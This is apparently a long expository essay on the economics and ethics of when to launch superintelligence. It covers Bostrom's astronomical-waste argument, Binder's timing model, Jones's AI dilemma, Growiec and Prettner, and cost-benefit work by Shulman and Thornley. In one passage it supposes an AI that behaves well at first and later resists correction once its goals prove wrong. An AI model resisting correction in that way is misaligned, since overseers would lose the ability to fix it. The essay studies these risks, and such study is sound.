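If everyone who might ever live counts, the roughly 62 million people who die in a year of waiting are a tiny share of those with something at stake. Waiting still does harm in two ways: it postpones the long future that might follow a successful launch, and it gives other disasters more time to prevent that future. The postponement matters very little, even though it seems enormous, but the risk of other disasters can determine when to launch.

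### Lives lost per second

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated the loss from postponement more than 20 years before he published his models of launch dates. The paper is about settling space rather than building AI. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10^13 (ten trillion) stars.

With advanced technology, he suggests, the resources around one star could power computers that perform 10^42 operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so each star could support 10^25 simulated people at a time, and the supercluster 10^38. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay loses 10^38 possible lives, which he converts to about 10^29 a second. (Exact division gives about 3 × 10^28, but the argument doesn't depend on the difference.)

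For readers who doubt that a simulated person is a person, Bostrom assumes instead that an average star could sustain ten billion biological humans. The loss is then more than ten trillion possible lives for each second of delay.

On either figure, settling space one second sooner would do more good than almost anything else a philanthropist could do. Bostrom's argument also works for non-utilitarians, as long as they don't give a person's welfare less weight because many other people are happy, and don't heavily discount later welfare. It seems to follow that anyone who cares about future generations should want advanced technology as fast as possible.

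### Why safety outweighs speed

Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. A delay would therefore lose a minute fraction of the future, while an existential catastrophe would lose nearly all of it. He defines an existential risk as one that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He calculates that lowering this risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

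If civilization would last a billion years at a constant size, each year of delay loses a billionth of its value. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point gains a hundredth of its value, as much as ten million years of delay would lose. For a future of several billion years, the equivalent delay is several times longer.

The conclusion holds even if the future is far shorter than a billion years. If it lasted only 10,000 years, lowering the risk by one percentage point would still be worth a century of delay. In the worked case from earlier sections, where the risk starts at 20% and safety progress cuts it by 10% a year, the first year of waiting lowers it by two points.

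*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the same reasoning to people who want to hurry AI for the sake of a cosmic future. By their own reasoning, humanity might lose a galaxy for each year of delay, but it could lose the whole cosmos if it went extinct. The argument depends on the assumption that little of value would follow a catastrophe, which is less clear if AIs that replaced humanity could have good lives.

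Bostrom's 2003 paper reaches a different conclusion for utilitarians with a person-affecting view. If none of the six billion people then alive would live long enough to benefit from settling space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. He considers that a very large disaster, but roughly on the scale of world poverty or disease, so preventing it would not automatically come before everything else.

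Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident, however, to put the chance of a breakthrough in life extension within our lifetimes below about 1%. Even a 1% chance of living for perhaps billions of years could be worth an astronomical amount to people alive today, if extra life and resources don't lose their value too quickly. They would then have far more to lose in a catastrophe, but they would also need the technology to arrive before they died. Bostrom concludes that a person-affecting utilitarian should emphasize speed and balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of extinction, while a total utilitarian should always choose safety when it conflicts with speed.

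### How other dangers set the date

Even if postponement itself sacrifices almost nothing, waiting until superintelligence is perfectly safe may not be best, because each year of waiting is another year in which something else could cause extinction. Damon Binder built a simple timing model around this trade-off in 2021. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the same condition for when waiting is worthwhile and credits it to Binder and to Bostrom's 2026 paper.

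In Binder's model, humanity faces a risk of extinction each year until it launches superintelligence. A successful launch ends that risk and lets humanity achieve its full potential, while a failed launch kills everyone. The only aim is to make a successful launch as likely as possible, so nothing else counts, including how many people die of old age before then.

If u is the extinction hazard, the chance of surviving the wait and then launching successfully at time t is

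e^(−ut) × (1 − p0 e^(−rt))

Waiting pays as long as safety research raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion each year than the hazard takes away. By the same steps as in the model for people now alive, the risk at which to launch is u/(u + r), and the best delay is

t = (1/r) ln[p0(u + r)/u]

So the extinction hazard replaces a person's chance of dying. The next table compares the results with those of Bostrom's basic model. The last two columns are new calculations from the formula.

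| Starting risk and yearly safety progress | Only people now alive | Every generation, extinction hazard 0.1% a year | Every generation, extinction hazard 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% risk, 1% progress | At once | 79 years | At once |
| 20% risk, 10% progress | 8 months | 29 years | 8 years |
| 20% risk, 50% progress | 2.6 years | 7 years | 3.8 years |
| 50% risk, 10% progress | 9.4 years | 38 years | 17 years |
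| 80% risk, 10% progress | 13.8 years | 42 years | 21 years |

In the worked case, a hazard of 0.1% calls for waiting 29 years and launching at a risk of just under 1%. Roughly a quarter of the people now alive would die before then. Counting only the living and counting every generation lead to the most different answers when safety progress is slow. If progress is 1% a year, someone who counts only the living should launch immediately at a risk of 20%, while someone who counts every generation should wait 79 years and launch at a risk of 9%.

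Most of the benefit of the 29-year wait comes in the first decade or two. Launching at once gives an 80% chance of success, waiting ten years gives 92%, waiting 20 gives 95.6%, and waiting 29 gives 96.2%. A small error about the hazard or the rate of progress would matter more than the last nine years of waiting, so the 29-year figure is not a precise recommendation.

If humanity has a 1% chance of being wiped out each year, counting every future generation supports nearly the same delay as counting only people now alive. The best delay in the worked case is then eight years, and Bostrom's basic model gives seven to 11 years for people now alive once it uses realistic death rates. The results are close because an average person's chance of dying in a given year is also about 1%, so the risk from waiting is similar in both cases.

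Binder points out that most decision-makers care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals or descendants, than about the survival of humanity. They face more danger each year than humanity does, so they should accept more risk from launching AI. In the worked case, humanity should launch when the risk is about 0.9%. A government that saw a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war should launch at about 8.7%, and a person with Bostrom's 2.5% yearly chance of dying should launch at 18.6%.

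He adds that publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire, because a self-interested government might want to launch before launching is good for humanity. Suppose the risk is 15% and a new technique cuts it to 8%. The government launches at once, although humanity would do better to wait. Without the technique, though, the same government would have launched about five years later at a risk of 8.7%, which is slightly worse. So the technique does harm only if someone more careful would have gained control of the decision during those five years.

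### How large the extinction hazard is

Nobody can measure the extinction hazard directly. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, takes his figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the total risk from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If those were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a very long time.

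Human-made dangers are much larger. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at about one in six, and the risk from AI alone at about one in ten. That leaves roughly 7% a century for everything else, or about 0.07% a year, which would make the best delay in the worked case 32 years. These estimates are one philosopher's judgments, but they suggest that 0.1% a year is a more reasonable starting point than 1%.

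McAleese guesses that launching superintelligence in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk, and that each year of safety research would cut the risk by one percentage point. Delay then lowers the total risk as long as other dangers add less than about 1% a year. Because he assumes the rate of progress stays constant, if other dangers added only 0.1% a year, it would be best to wait the whole 50 years until the problem was solved. He acknowledges that the constant rate is a guess, and it makes long waits look better than they are if research gets harder.

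The hazard from other extinction risks also limits how much safety is worth waiting for. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends developing AI slowly enough to make existential risk negligible, for example less than 0.001% a century. In the worked case, reducing the launch risk to 0.001% would take about 94 years. With an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 9% chance of destroying itself in some other way before then. Waiting that long would be right only if the other dangers came to about 1 in 10,000 per century, which is Ord's figure for natural risks alone.

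### When concern for the future favours speed

Even someone who counts every future generation should launch AI at once if the risk of extinction from other causes is high enough. In the worked case, that risk would have to exceed 2.6% a year, which would make extinction within a century more than 90% likely. Hardly anyone is that pessimistic. But if safety progress is only 1% a year, the threshold drops to about 0.25%, so the case for speed is much easier to make when safety research is nearly useless.

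A slowdown can also increase the danger. Gan distinguishes the hazard of keeping an AI system in use, which builds up month by month, from the hazard of each step to a stronger system. If developers take the same steps more slowly without learning more about safety, the steps are just as dangerous, and the world is exposed to each system for longer.

In Gan's numerical scenario, much depends on using the time well. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe over an 18-month period of rapid progress is 75%. A company could instead put all its computing power into safety research for up to a year, then follow its original development path, using its growing stock of chips to keep pace while continuing the safety work. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to keep the monthly risk below a set limit. The scenario rests on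 the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive such research would be.

A pause might also become a permanent ban. Under Bostrom's 2003 definition, that could itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would survive but never achieve most of its potential. In the worked case with a 0.1% hazard, a 29-year pause raises the chance of success from 80% to 96%, but launching immediately would be better if the pause had more than about a 17% chance of never ending. If the pause had a 1% chance of becoming permanent each year, the best delay would fall from 29 years to seven.

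Those figures are based on the assumption that a permanent ban is no better than extinction, which is too pessimistic. Without superintelligence, people could still live well on Earth for millions of years, and they might settle space. Only someone who thinks nearly all the value of the future depends on superintelligence should consider the two outcomes equally bad.

### Growing out of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, offer a broader argument for speed. They suppose that each level of technology has its own yearly risk of catastrophe. If humanity has to pass through a dangerous level to reach a safer one, moving faster means fewer years in danger. For example, at a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is 9.5% if the dangerous stage lasts a century and 4.9% if it lasts 50 years.

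Stopping is the worst choice in this model. Humanity would remain in some danger every year, and even a small constant risk makes catastrophe certain eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 is less than one in 20,000.

The argument depends on later technology being safer, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why it might be. As people get richer, another dollar of consumption adds less to their lives, while their lives become more worth protecting. A sensible government would therefore spend a growing share of income on safety. The hazard would rise at first, because poor societies accept dangerous technologies for the sake of growth, and fall later. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly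 enough as people get richer.

In the paper's main simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ahead by ten years in all technology at once would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

That gain is small beside what AI safety research might achieve. In the worked case, ten years of research lowers the risk at launch from 20% to about 7%. If faster growth brought superintelligence forward by ten years without speeding up safety research, the loss from the missed research would be nearly 20 times that gain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their result assumes everything affecting the hazard speeds up together. They give an example in which protective measures improve on a fixed schedule and faster technology reduces the chance of survival to zero.

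They also distinguish the risks of developing a technology from the risks of having it. If each experiment carries a fixed danger, running it sooner doesn't change the total danger. Launching superintelligence is much more like such an experiment than like a long stay at a dangerous level of technology, so their argument for speed applies mainly to the other dangers people face while waiting for it.

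In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, faster growth does increase the danger from experiments if that danger rises more than proportionally with their pace. For instance, running twice as many risky projects at once could leave too few skilled people to supervise each one.

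The philosopher David Thorstad criticized an earlier version of the model, by Aschenbrenner alone. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, he objected that the model made risk depend on how much people consume, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself. In the 2024 version, risk rises with technology unless people give up consumption to reduce it, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers him. It does answer his narrow objection about the source of risk, but it doesn't show that real governments will spend enough on safety, and they accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

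### Whether progress also brings the end nearer

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Ord points out a gap in the usual argument for faster progress. He considers what would happen if every kind of progress, moral and political as well as technical, moved ahead by one year. The answer depends on what eventually ends human history.

Suppose a year of life for everyone is worth 1 today and will be worth 10 by humanity's last year. If the end comes on a fixed date, perhaps because the sun makes Earth uninhabitable, speeding up progress by a year means skipping a year worth 1 and gaining one worth 10. But if progress itself causes the end, for example through a weapon that destroys everyone, the end also comes a year sooner, so people skip a year worth 1 and gain nothing. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps improving, where the listener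 reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

He doesn't try to determine which kind of ending is more likely, and he says he is not arguing that progress is bad. He argues that the question can't be answered from evidence about how much progress has improved life so far. Economic models often obscure this question by assuming that progress continues forever, so there is always a better year to bring forward.

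Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that if no level of technology is ever safe, faster progress can't raise the risk of catastrophe, because catastrophe is certain anyway. Their result doesn't account for timing. Faster progress can still make the catastrophe happen sooner, which matters to everyone who would have lived in the years between.

Ord's argument removes a reason to hurry toward superintelligence more than it adds a reason to wait. If the launch risk didn't depend on the date, people would lose a year of ordinary life by launching a year earlier if the launch failed. If it succeeded and an outside event ended history much later, they would gain a year of the better life that followed the launch. On an impersonal view, both effects are tiny compared with the effect of changing the launch risk by even one percentage point.

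### Smaller and less predictable stakes

The argument for patience assumes that preventing a catastrophe now will still make a difference in the distant future. Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, examines the worry that it won't. People may be able to change the world a century from now, but later events could undo the effect long before a million years have passed. Preventing one extinction does little for the distant future if another follows soon after.

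Tarsney finds that the case for longtermism looks robust if one is willing to maximize expected value regardless of the odds. On some plausible assumptions, though, the case depends heavily on minuscule probabilities of enormous benefits, and many people think it unreasonable to base decisions on such probabilities.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) describes a comparison by Tarsney between two ways a donor could spend a million dollars. One produces a certain gain of 10,000 quality-adjusted life-years (years of life multiplied by a score for how good they are). The other slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. If humanity later spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, the second option is better as long as the extinction risk stays below about 1.34% a century. Thorstad thinks it more plausible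 that settlers would spend a thousand years developing each new home before moving on, which lowers that threshold to about 0.145% a century.

These thresholds apply to a donor with a million dollars, who can change the chance of extinction only very slightly. A decision about when to launch superintelligence could change it by several percentage points. The objection that the probabilities are minuscule is therefore weaker for that decision, although nobody knows how likely humanity is to ever fill a supercluster.

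Thorstad objects more generally that the huge estimates of future lives leave out the risks that later generations will face. The philosopher William MacAskill has imagined ten billion people living on Earth in each century for 500 million years, which comes to 5 × 10^16 future lives. If every century carried a 20% risk of extinction, humanity could expect only about four more centuries and 40 billion future lives. At a 1% risk per century, it could expect about a trillion lives.

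At the higher risk, the delay worth accepting for one more percentage point of survival also falls, from Bostrom's ten million years to about four. The usual reply is that we live in a temporary "time of perils", after which the risk will drop to a very low level and stay there. Binder's model incorporates this view by assuming that a successful launch ends all other dangers.

Without that assumption, the future is much less valuable, but the best launch date isn't necessarily earlier. If superintelligence only halved the extinction hazard, from 0.1% a year to 0.05%, the best delay in the worked case would rise from 29 years to about 36, because a launch that gives less protection against other dangers justifies less risk. (This and the remaining figures for the worked case are new calculations.) The size of the future matters more when a planner must weigh later generations against people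 who will die during the wait.

The future population may also be smaller because of low birth rates. Thorstad notes that women in most rich countries have fewer than two children on average, and that birth rates are falling nearly everywhere. He cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will be born, even without a disaster. A successful launch could easily upset that projection, since people who stayed young for centuries might have children at any point during that time.

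If the projection is right, though, 30 billion people are still to be born. That is fewer than four for each person now alive, so the deaths during a year of waiting are no longer negligible. With 63 million deaths a year and an extinction hazard of 0.1%, the best delay in the worked case is about 20 years. That is about nine years shorter than the best delay for an astronomically large future population, but still well above the seven to 11 years that are best for people now alive.

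## A planner who weighs growth against extinction

Superintelligence could make people much richer as well as longer-lived, and economists who study it usually start with the gains in wealth. They imagine a planner who decides on everyone's behalf how large a chance of extinction to accept in exchange for faster growth.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones built the best-known model of this choice. The figures below come from his 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, whose final version appeared as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024).

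### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's simplest model, the planner can switch an advanced AI on and later off. While it runs, consumption per person (what someone spends on goods and services in a year) grows at a rate g, and each year the AI has a chance δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has risen from c0 to c0 e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount every year forever.

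Let u(c) be the value of a year of life at consumption c, with death counted as zero. If there are N people and the discount rate is ρ, the planner chooses T to maximize

W = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c0 e^(gT))

Dividing by ρ adds up all future years after discounting. The sum also includes people born later, so if the population grows at a rate of n a year, the growing number of people offsets part of the discounting, and ρ becomes ρ − n. A planner who discounts at 3% in a population growing by 1% a year in effect discounts humanity's total well-being at 2%.

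Running the AI for one more year brings a chance δ of losing u(c) for each person. It also brings extra consumption of g × c, and each extra unit adds u′(c) to the value of a year. The planner should stop when the two are equal, which happens when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. N and ρ have cancelled out because every generation has the same amount to gain and the same amount to lose. In this model, the planner therefore stops at the same point whether one generation counts or a thousand.

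Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is now worth about six years of consumption. The estimate is based on the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a government or person will spend to prevent one expected death. If that amount is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, each year is worth $250,000, or about six times the average yearly consumption of about $40,000.

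He then supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year, that nothing grows when the AI is off, and that the extinction risk is 1% a year, though he calls his risk figures "completely made up". The ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is then 10, so the AI should run until people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called curvature. When someone's consumption doubles, the next dollar is worth half as much to them if curvature is 1 (logarithmic utility), a quarter as much if it is 2, and an eighth as much if it is 3.

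| Curvature | How long the AI runs | Final consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on in any row of the table. The risk figure is made up, and with logarithmic utility, doubling it changes the advice from running the AI for 40 years to never running it.

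### What more money can buy

Jones's model values a year of life at 6 + ln(c) with logarithmic utility and at 7 − 1/c with curvature 2, where c is consumption relative to today's American level. Both formulas give 6 today, but they diverge as people get richer. The logarithmic value rises without limit, reaching 10 when consumption is 55 times today's level, while the value with curvature 2 always stays below 7.

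An average American's life is therefore already six-sevenths as good as unlimited wealth could make it. That wealth would make each year about 17% better, while extinction would take away all of the year's value. Growing richer reduces the value of extra consumption but not the value of the life that a catastrophe would end.

(In Bostrom's models, life after a successful launch is often twice as good as life now. On the curvature-2 formula, higher consumption alone could never achieve that. With logarithmic utility it would take a 400-fold increase.)

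The same reasoning applies to differences between people. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, Jones points out that an extra $1,000 matters much more to a poor person than to a rich one. At a risk of 2% a year and a curvature of 2, an average American should refuse to run the AI at all, while someone with half as much to spend should want it on for about five years, at a total risk of 10%. This comparison is a new calculation from Jones's formula. Jones also worries that the entrepreneurs building AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

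Most estimates of curvature are above 1, but they describe individuals' ordinary choices about money. Nobody has observed people choosing between extinction and a 55-fold increase in income. Jones distrusts logarithmic utility because a planner with curvature of 1 or less would accept any risk short of certain extinction if AI could deliver infinite consumption at once.

### When AI also lengthens lives

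In Jones's second model, the planner either launches AI once, with an immediate chance δ that everyone dies, or never launches it. Consumption grows by 2% a year without AI. If b is the birth rate and m the death rate, the value of the future is

U(g, m) = ∫ e^(−ρt) × N0 e^((b−m)t) × u(c0 e^(gt)) dt

where N0 is today's population and the sum runs over all future time. Launching is worthwhile if (1 − δ) × U with AI exceeds U without it, so the highest tolerable risk is 1 minus the ratio of U without AI to U with it.

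Jones assumes that 1% of people die each year, which means a life expectancy of 100 years. He then supposes AI halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest tolerable extinction risk.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
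| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With curvature 2, going from 10% growth to infinite riches raises the tolerable extinction risk by about two percentage points, while halving the death rate raises it by 24. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units". Both change how many years people live, so the benefit of living longer doesn't shrink as people get richer.

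Most of the increase comes from the lower death rate. Jones sets ρ − b at 1%, so with a death rate of 1%, each future year counts 2% less than the one before, and all future years together are worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death rate raises the total to 1/0.015, or about 67. Someone trading 50 for a gamble on 67 should accept up to a 25% chance of getting nothing. The extra consumption accounts for the remaining few points.

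Without discounting, births or growth, Jones's formula would reduce to 1 − m1/m0, which is Bostrom's condition for launching now or never. Bostrom gets 97% and Jones less than 30% mainly because Bostrom assumes a much larger fall in the death rate and, in that first model, does not discount.

Measuring individual deaths and extinction in the same unit is also a moral assumption. Jones points out that his planner considers a tenth of the population dying exactly as bad as a 10% chance that everybody dies. Many people think the second is worse, and they would tolerate less risk than the table suggests.

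### Longer lives or more people?

The birth rate and the discount rate appear in Jones's formula only as the difference ρ − b, which makes it easy to change who counts. A planner who counts only people now alive sets b to zero. The table does this for curvature 2 and 10% growth. (All its figures except the 4.9% and 29% are new calculations, as is the reading of those two figures in terms of who counts.)

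| Who counts, and the discount rate | Tolerable risk, deaths unchanged | Tolerable risk, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive, 0% | 3.5% | 52% |
| People now alive, 1% | 4.9% | 29% |
| Every generation, 2%, birth rate stays at 1% | 4.9% | 29% |
| Every generation, 2%, birth rate falls as much as the death rate | 4.9% | 4.9% |

The two middle rows match because a planner who ignores future births and discounts at 1% makes the same calculation as one who counts a 1% birth rate and discounts at 2%. Jones's headline figure of 29% is therefore consistent with either counting later generations or ignoring them.

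In the last row, people live twice as long but have fewer children, so the population is no larger. On an impersonal view, the longer lives add nothing, because the total number of life-years is the same and it doesn't matter who lives them. The planner again accepts a 4.9% risk of extinction, for the economic gains. Someone who counts only people now alive would still accept 29%, because those people get the extra years.

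Whether AI lowers death rates matters most when remote generations get more weight. Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%, keeping curvature at 2 and assuming infinite consumption. If AI leaves death rates alone, the tolerable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because a longer future is at stake. If AI halves the death rate, the tolerable risk rises from 30% to 91%.

The surprising 91% figure comes from population growth. With the birth rate held constant, a lower death rate permanently raises annual population growth by half a percentage point. Because the planner discounts the future so lightly, this extra growth makes the future about 11 times as valuable as it would be without AI.

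Jones anticipates the objection and offers another example in which a fixed number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespan then doubles the population only once, and a planner who doesn't discount would accept a risk of up to 50%. That is still very high, but endless growth accounted for much of the earlier 91%. If resources eventually limit the population instead, so that longer lives leave room for fewer births, a planner with a discount rate of 0.1% should accept a risk of only about 0.5%. A longtermist who wants to use Jones's model to defend a risky launch has to show that longer lives would mean more people in the long run.

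### Growth without AI, and time to make it safer

In Jones's simplest model, the economy grows only while the AI is running, which makes running it look more attractive. Houlden (2024), an online summary and extension also called *The AI Dilemma*, adds growth of 2% a year without the AI and spreads the extinction risk over the time the AI runs. In one case with nearly logarithmic utility, AI growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and the total extinction risk falls from 31% to 14%. In another case, the planner no longer runs the AI at all.

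Background growth also means that the discount rate no longer cancels out. With exactly logarithmic utility, the planner would run AI for 16 years at a discount rate of 5%, for ten years at 2%, and not at all at 1%. These figures are new calculations using Houlden's set-up. A patient planner expects ordinary growth to make later generations rich anyway, so AI mostly brings their wealth forward, while extinction would deprive them of everything. Here, giving more weight to remote generations clearly favours caution.

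Houlden then lets the planner pause before running the AI, with AI growth raised to 30%. A six-month pause cuts the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises the discounted value of the future only if curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9%. The largest gain is 3.27%. In the other cases the pause lowers the value because people wait longer for growth.

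If the planner can choose the length of the pause, and each year of waiting cuts the yearly risk by 10%, the best pauses in two of Houlden's cases are 5 and 13 years. These pauses reduce the yearly risk to about 0.6% and 0.27%, and the planner then runs the AI for much longer than without a pause.

In August 2025 Houlden reported a coding error that undermined the original post's conclusion that pausing was rarely worthwhile when extra consumption loses value quickly. The code had returned the best choice among similar ones instead of the best overall, and pausing comes out best in more cases once the error is corrected. A separate calculation for curvature 2 gives a best pause of about two and a half years at a 5% discount rate and about 14 years at 2%, although the pause at 5% improves the outcome only trivially.

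Even a planner who cares mainly about economic growth can have reason to wait, though Houlden notes that this holds only if the pause comes with investment in safety research.

### A much stricter answer

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask Jones's question about AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. In a version revised in April 2026, they assume growth of 1.75% a year without such AI and, in their main case, 30% with it. With a 3% discount rate, they find that a planner should accept an immediate extinction risk of 45% if utility is logarithmic, but only 0.28% if curvature is 1.5 and about 0.001% if it is 2. (One passage misprints the 0.28% as 0.0028%.)

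These last two figures are far below anything in Jones's tables, even though AI growth is three times as fast. The difference comes from the initial value of a year of life, which Jones set at six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead set the value of life to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. If average consumption is $40,000 a year, subsistence would be less than a dollar a year.

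At curvature 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, and at curvature 2 about 47,000. No one behaves as if that were true. If their main case is recalculated with Jones's value of six, the tolerable risks are much higher:

| Curvature | Growiec and Prettner's result | With a year of life worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
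| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

The last column and the implied values of life are new calculations. Curvature still matters a great deal, but the claim that a sensible planner would tolerate almost no risk depends on the choice of subsistence level. Neither column includes any reduction in deaths from disease or ageing, and including one would raise the tolerable risk.

Their conclusion that safety is worth a great deal holds up better. With logarithmic utility, a planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Using Jones's value of life lowers that only to about 80%. Jones himself takes up spending on safety in a 2025 paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

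Growiec and Prettner's figures support their claim that more patient planners accept a higher immediate risk, but only when curvature is 1 or less. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the tolerable risk from 45% to 88% with logarithmic utility (curvature 1), but reduces it from 0.28% to 0.08% at curvature 1.5. With logarithmic utility, faster growth keeps adding value forever, so a patient planner sees more to gain. At higher curvature, utility eventually approaches its ceiling with or without AI, and a patient planner cares less about getting there sooner.

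Unlike Jones, they allow for a catastrophe long after launch. An AI might behave well at first and then resist correction when its goals turn out to be wrong, or its rapid growth might slowly make the world more dangerous. In their main case at curvature 1.5, the planner would launch an AI certain to cause extinction if the extinction came at least 196 years after launch.

This follows from the 3% discount rate, which gives everything after year 196 only about 0.3% of the weight of the whole future, so people born in the 23rd century or later hardly count. At a discount rate of 1%, the planner would insist on at least 613 years before the catastrophe, and at 0.2% on more than 3,500. For a delayed catastrophe, then, giving remote generations more weight makes the planner much more cautious at every curvature tested.

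### Models without a single planner's sum

Gan reports the risk of catastrophe and the cost to customers separately, which avoids putting survival and money on one scale. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and 8% under a plan that puts safety research first. That plan gives up 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of the value over the first two. If safety research is as productive as the scenario's forecasters judge, the cheapest plan of this type spends seven and a half months on safety alone and costs 4.1% of the five-year value. A government can compare these figures without agreeing on the curvature of utility, but it still has to decide whether the lower risk is worth the cost.

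*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) replaces the planner with competing companies. In its model, once the market is large enough, companies race to build AGI even though achieving it has negative expected value for them. Knowing the right level of risk would not be enough to stop them. Policies that can help in some circumstances include mergers, limits on resources and ways for companies to bind themselves to restraint.

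Jones assumes throughout that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions this assumption and examines what incentives such a system would have to help or harm them. If leaving people alive sometimes served the system's goals, the risk of extinction would be lower than the chance of building such a system, both for Jones's planner and for Bostrom's.

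## Whether the safety of people now alive justifies the effort

Governments and donors can spend money on making AI safer without changing when it arrives. Longtermists often defend such spending by citing the vast number of people who might live after us. But an AI catastrophe would also kill everyone now alive, and people normally pay a lot to reduce their risk of dying. The danger to people now alive might therefore be enough to justify the spending.

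### A cost-benefit test for the United States

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make the fullest argument that the safety of people now alive justifies the effort. They take the method that American agencies use to judge road safety and pollution rules and apply it to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people. The causes they consider are AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

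The estimate of the danger comes mostly from Ord, who puts the risk over the next hundred years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk stays constant. Since some people would survive, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

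Shulman and Thornley recommend a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control agreements, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. To support the second figure, they ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours, and they find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000, but they don't derive the figure.

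To compare lives with dollars, Shulman and Thornley use the value of a statistical life, the amount people will spend to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. They start from the bottom of that range.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in the chance of a global catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
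| Expected American deaths prevented | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million each | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, if the benefit comes in ten years and the discount rate is 7% | $646 billion |
| Part of that value going to Americans already alive | $517 billion |
| Cost of the package | Under $400 billion |

The package passes a cost-benefit test even if the test gives no weight to foreigners or to Americans not yet born. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. If the calculation also uses the main value of a statistical life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

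The result is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because the package as a whole could pass the test even if the AI research achieved nothing. AI accounts for more than half of the risk in the calculation but at most $10 billion of the cost. Over 90% of the itemized spending goes to pandemics.

The AI spending can be assessed separately, though. On the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion is worth spending for Americans now alive if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 50,000 (a new calculation from their figures). Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century implies a risk of about 1% in the next decade, so the research would have to remove only about one five-hundredth of that risk.

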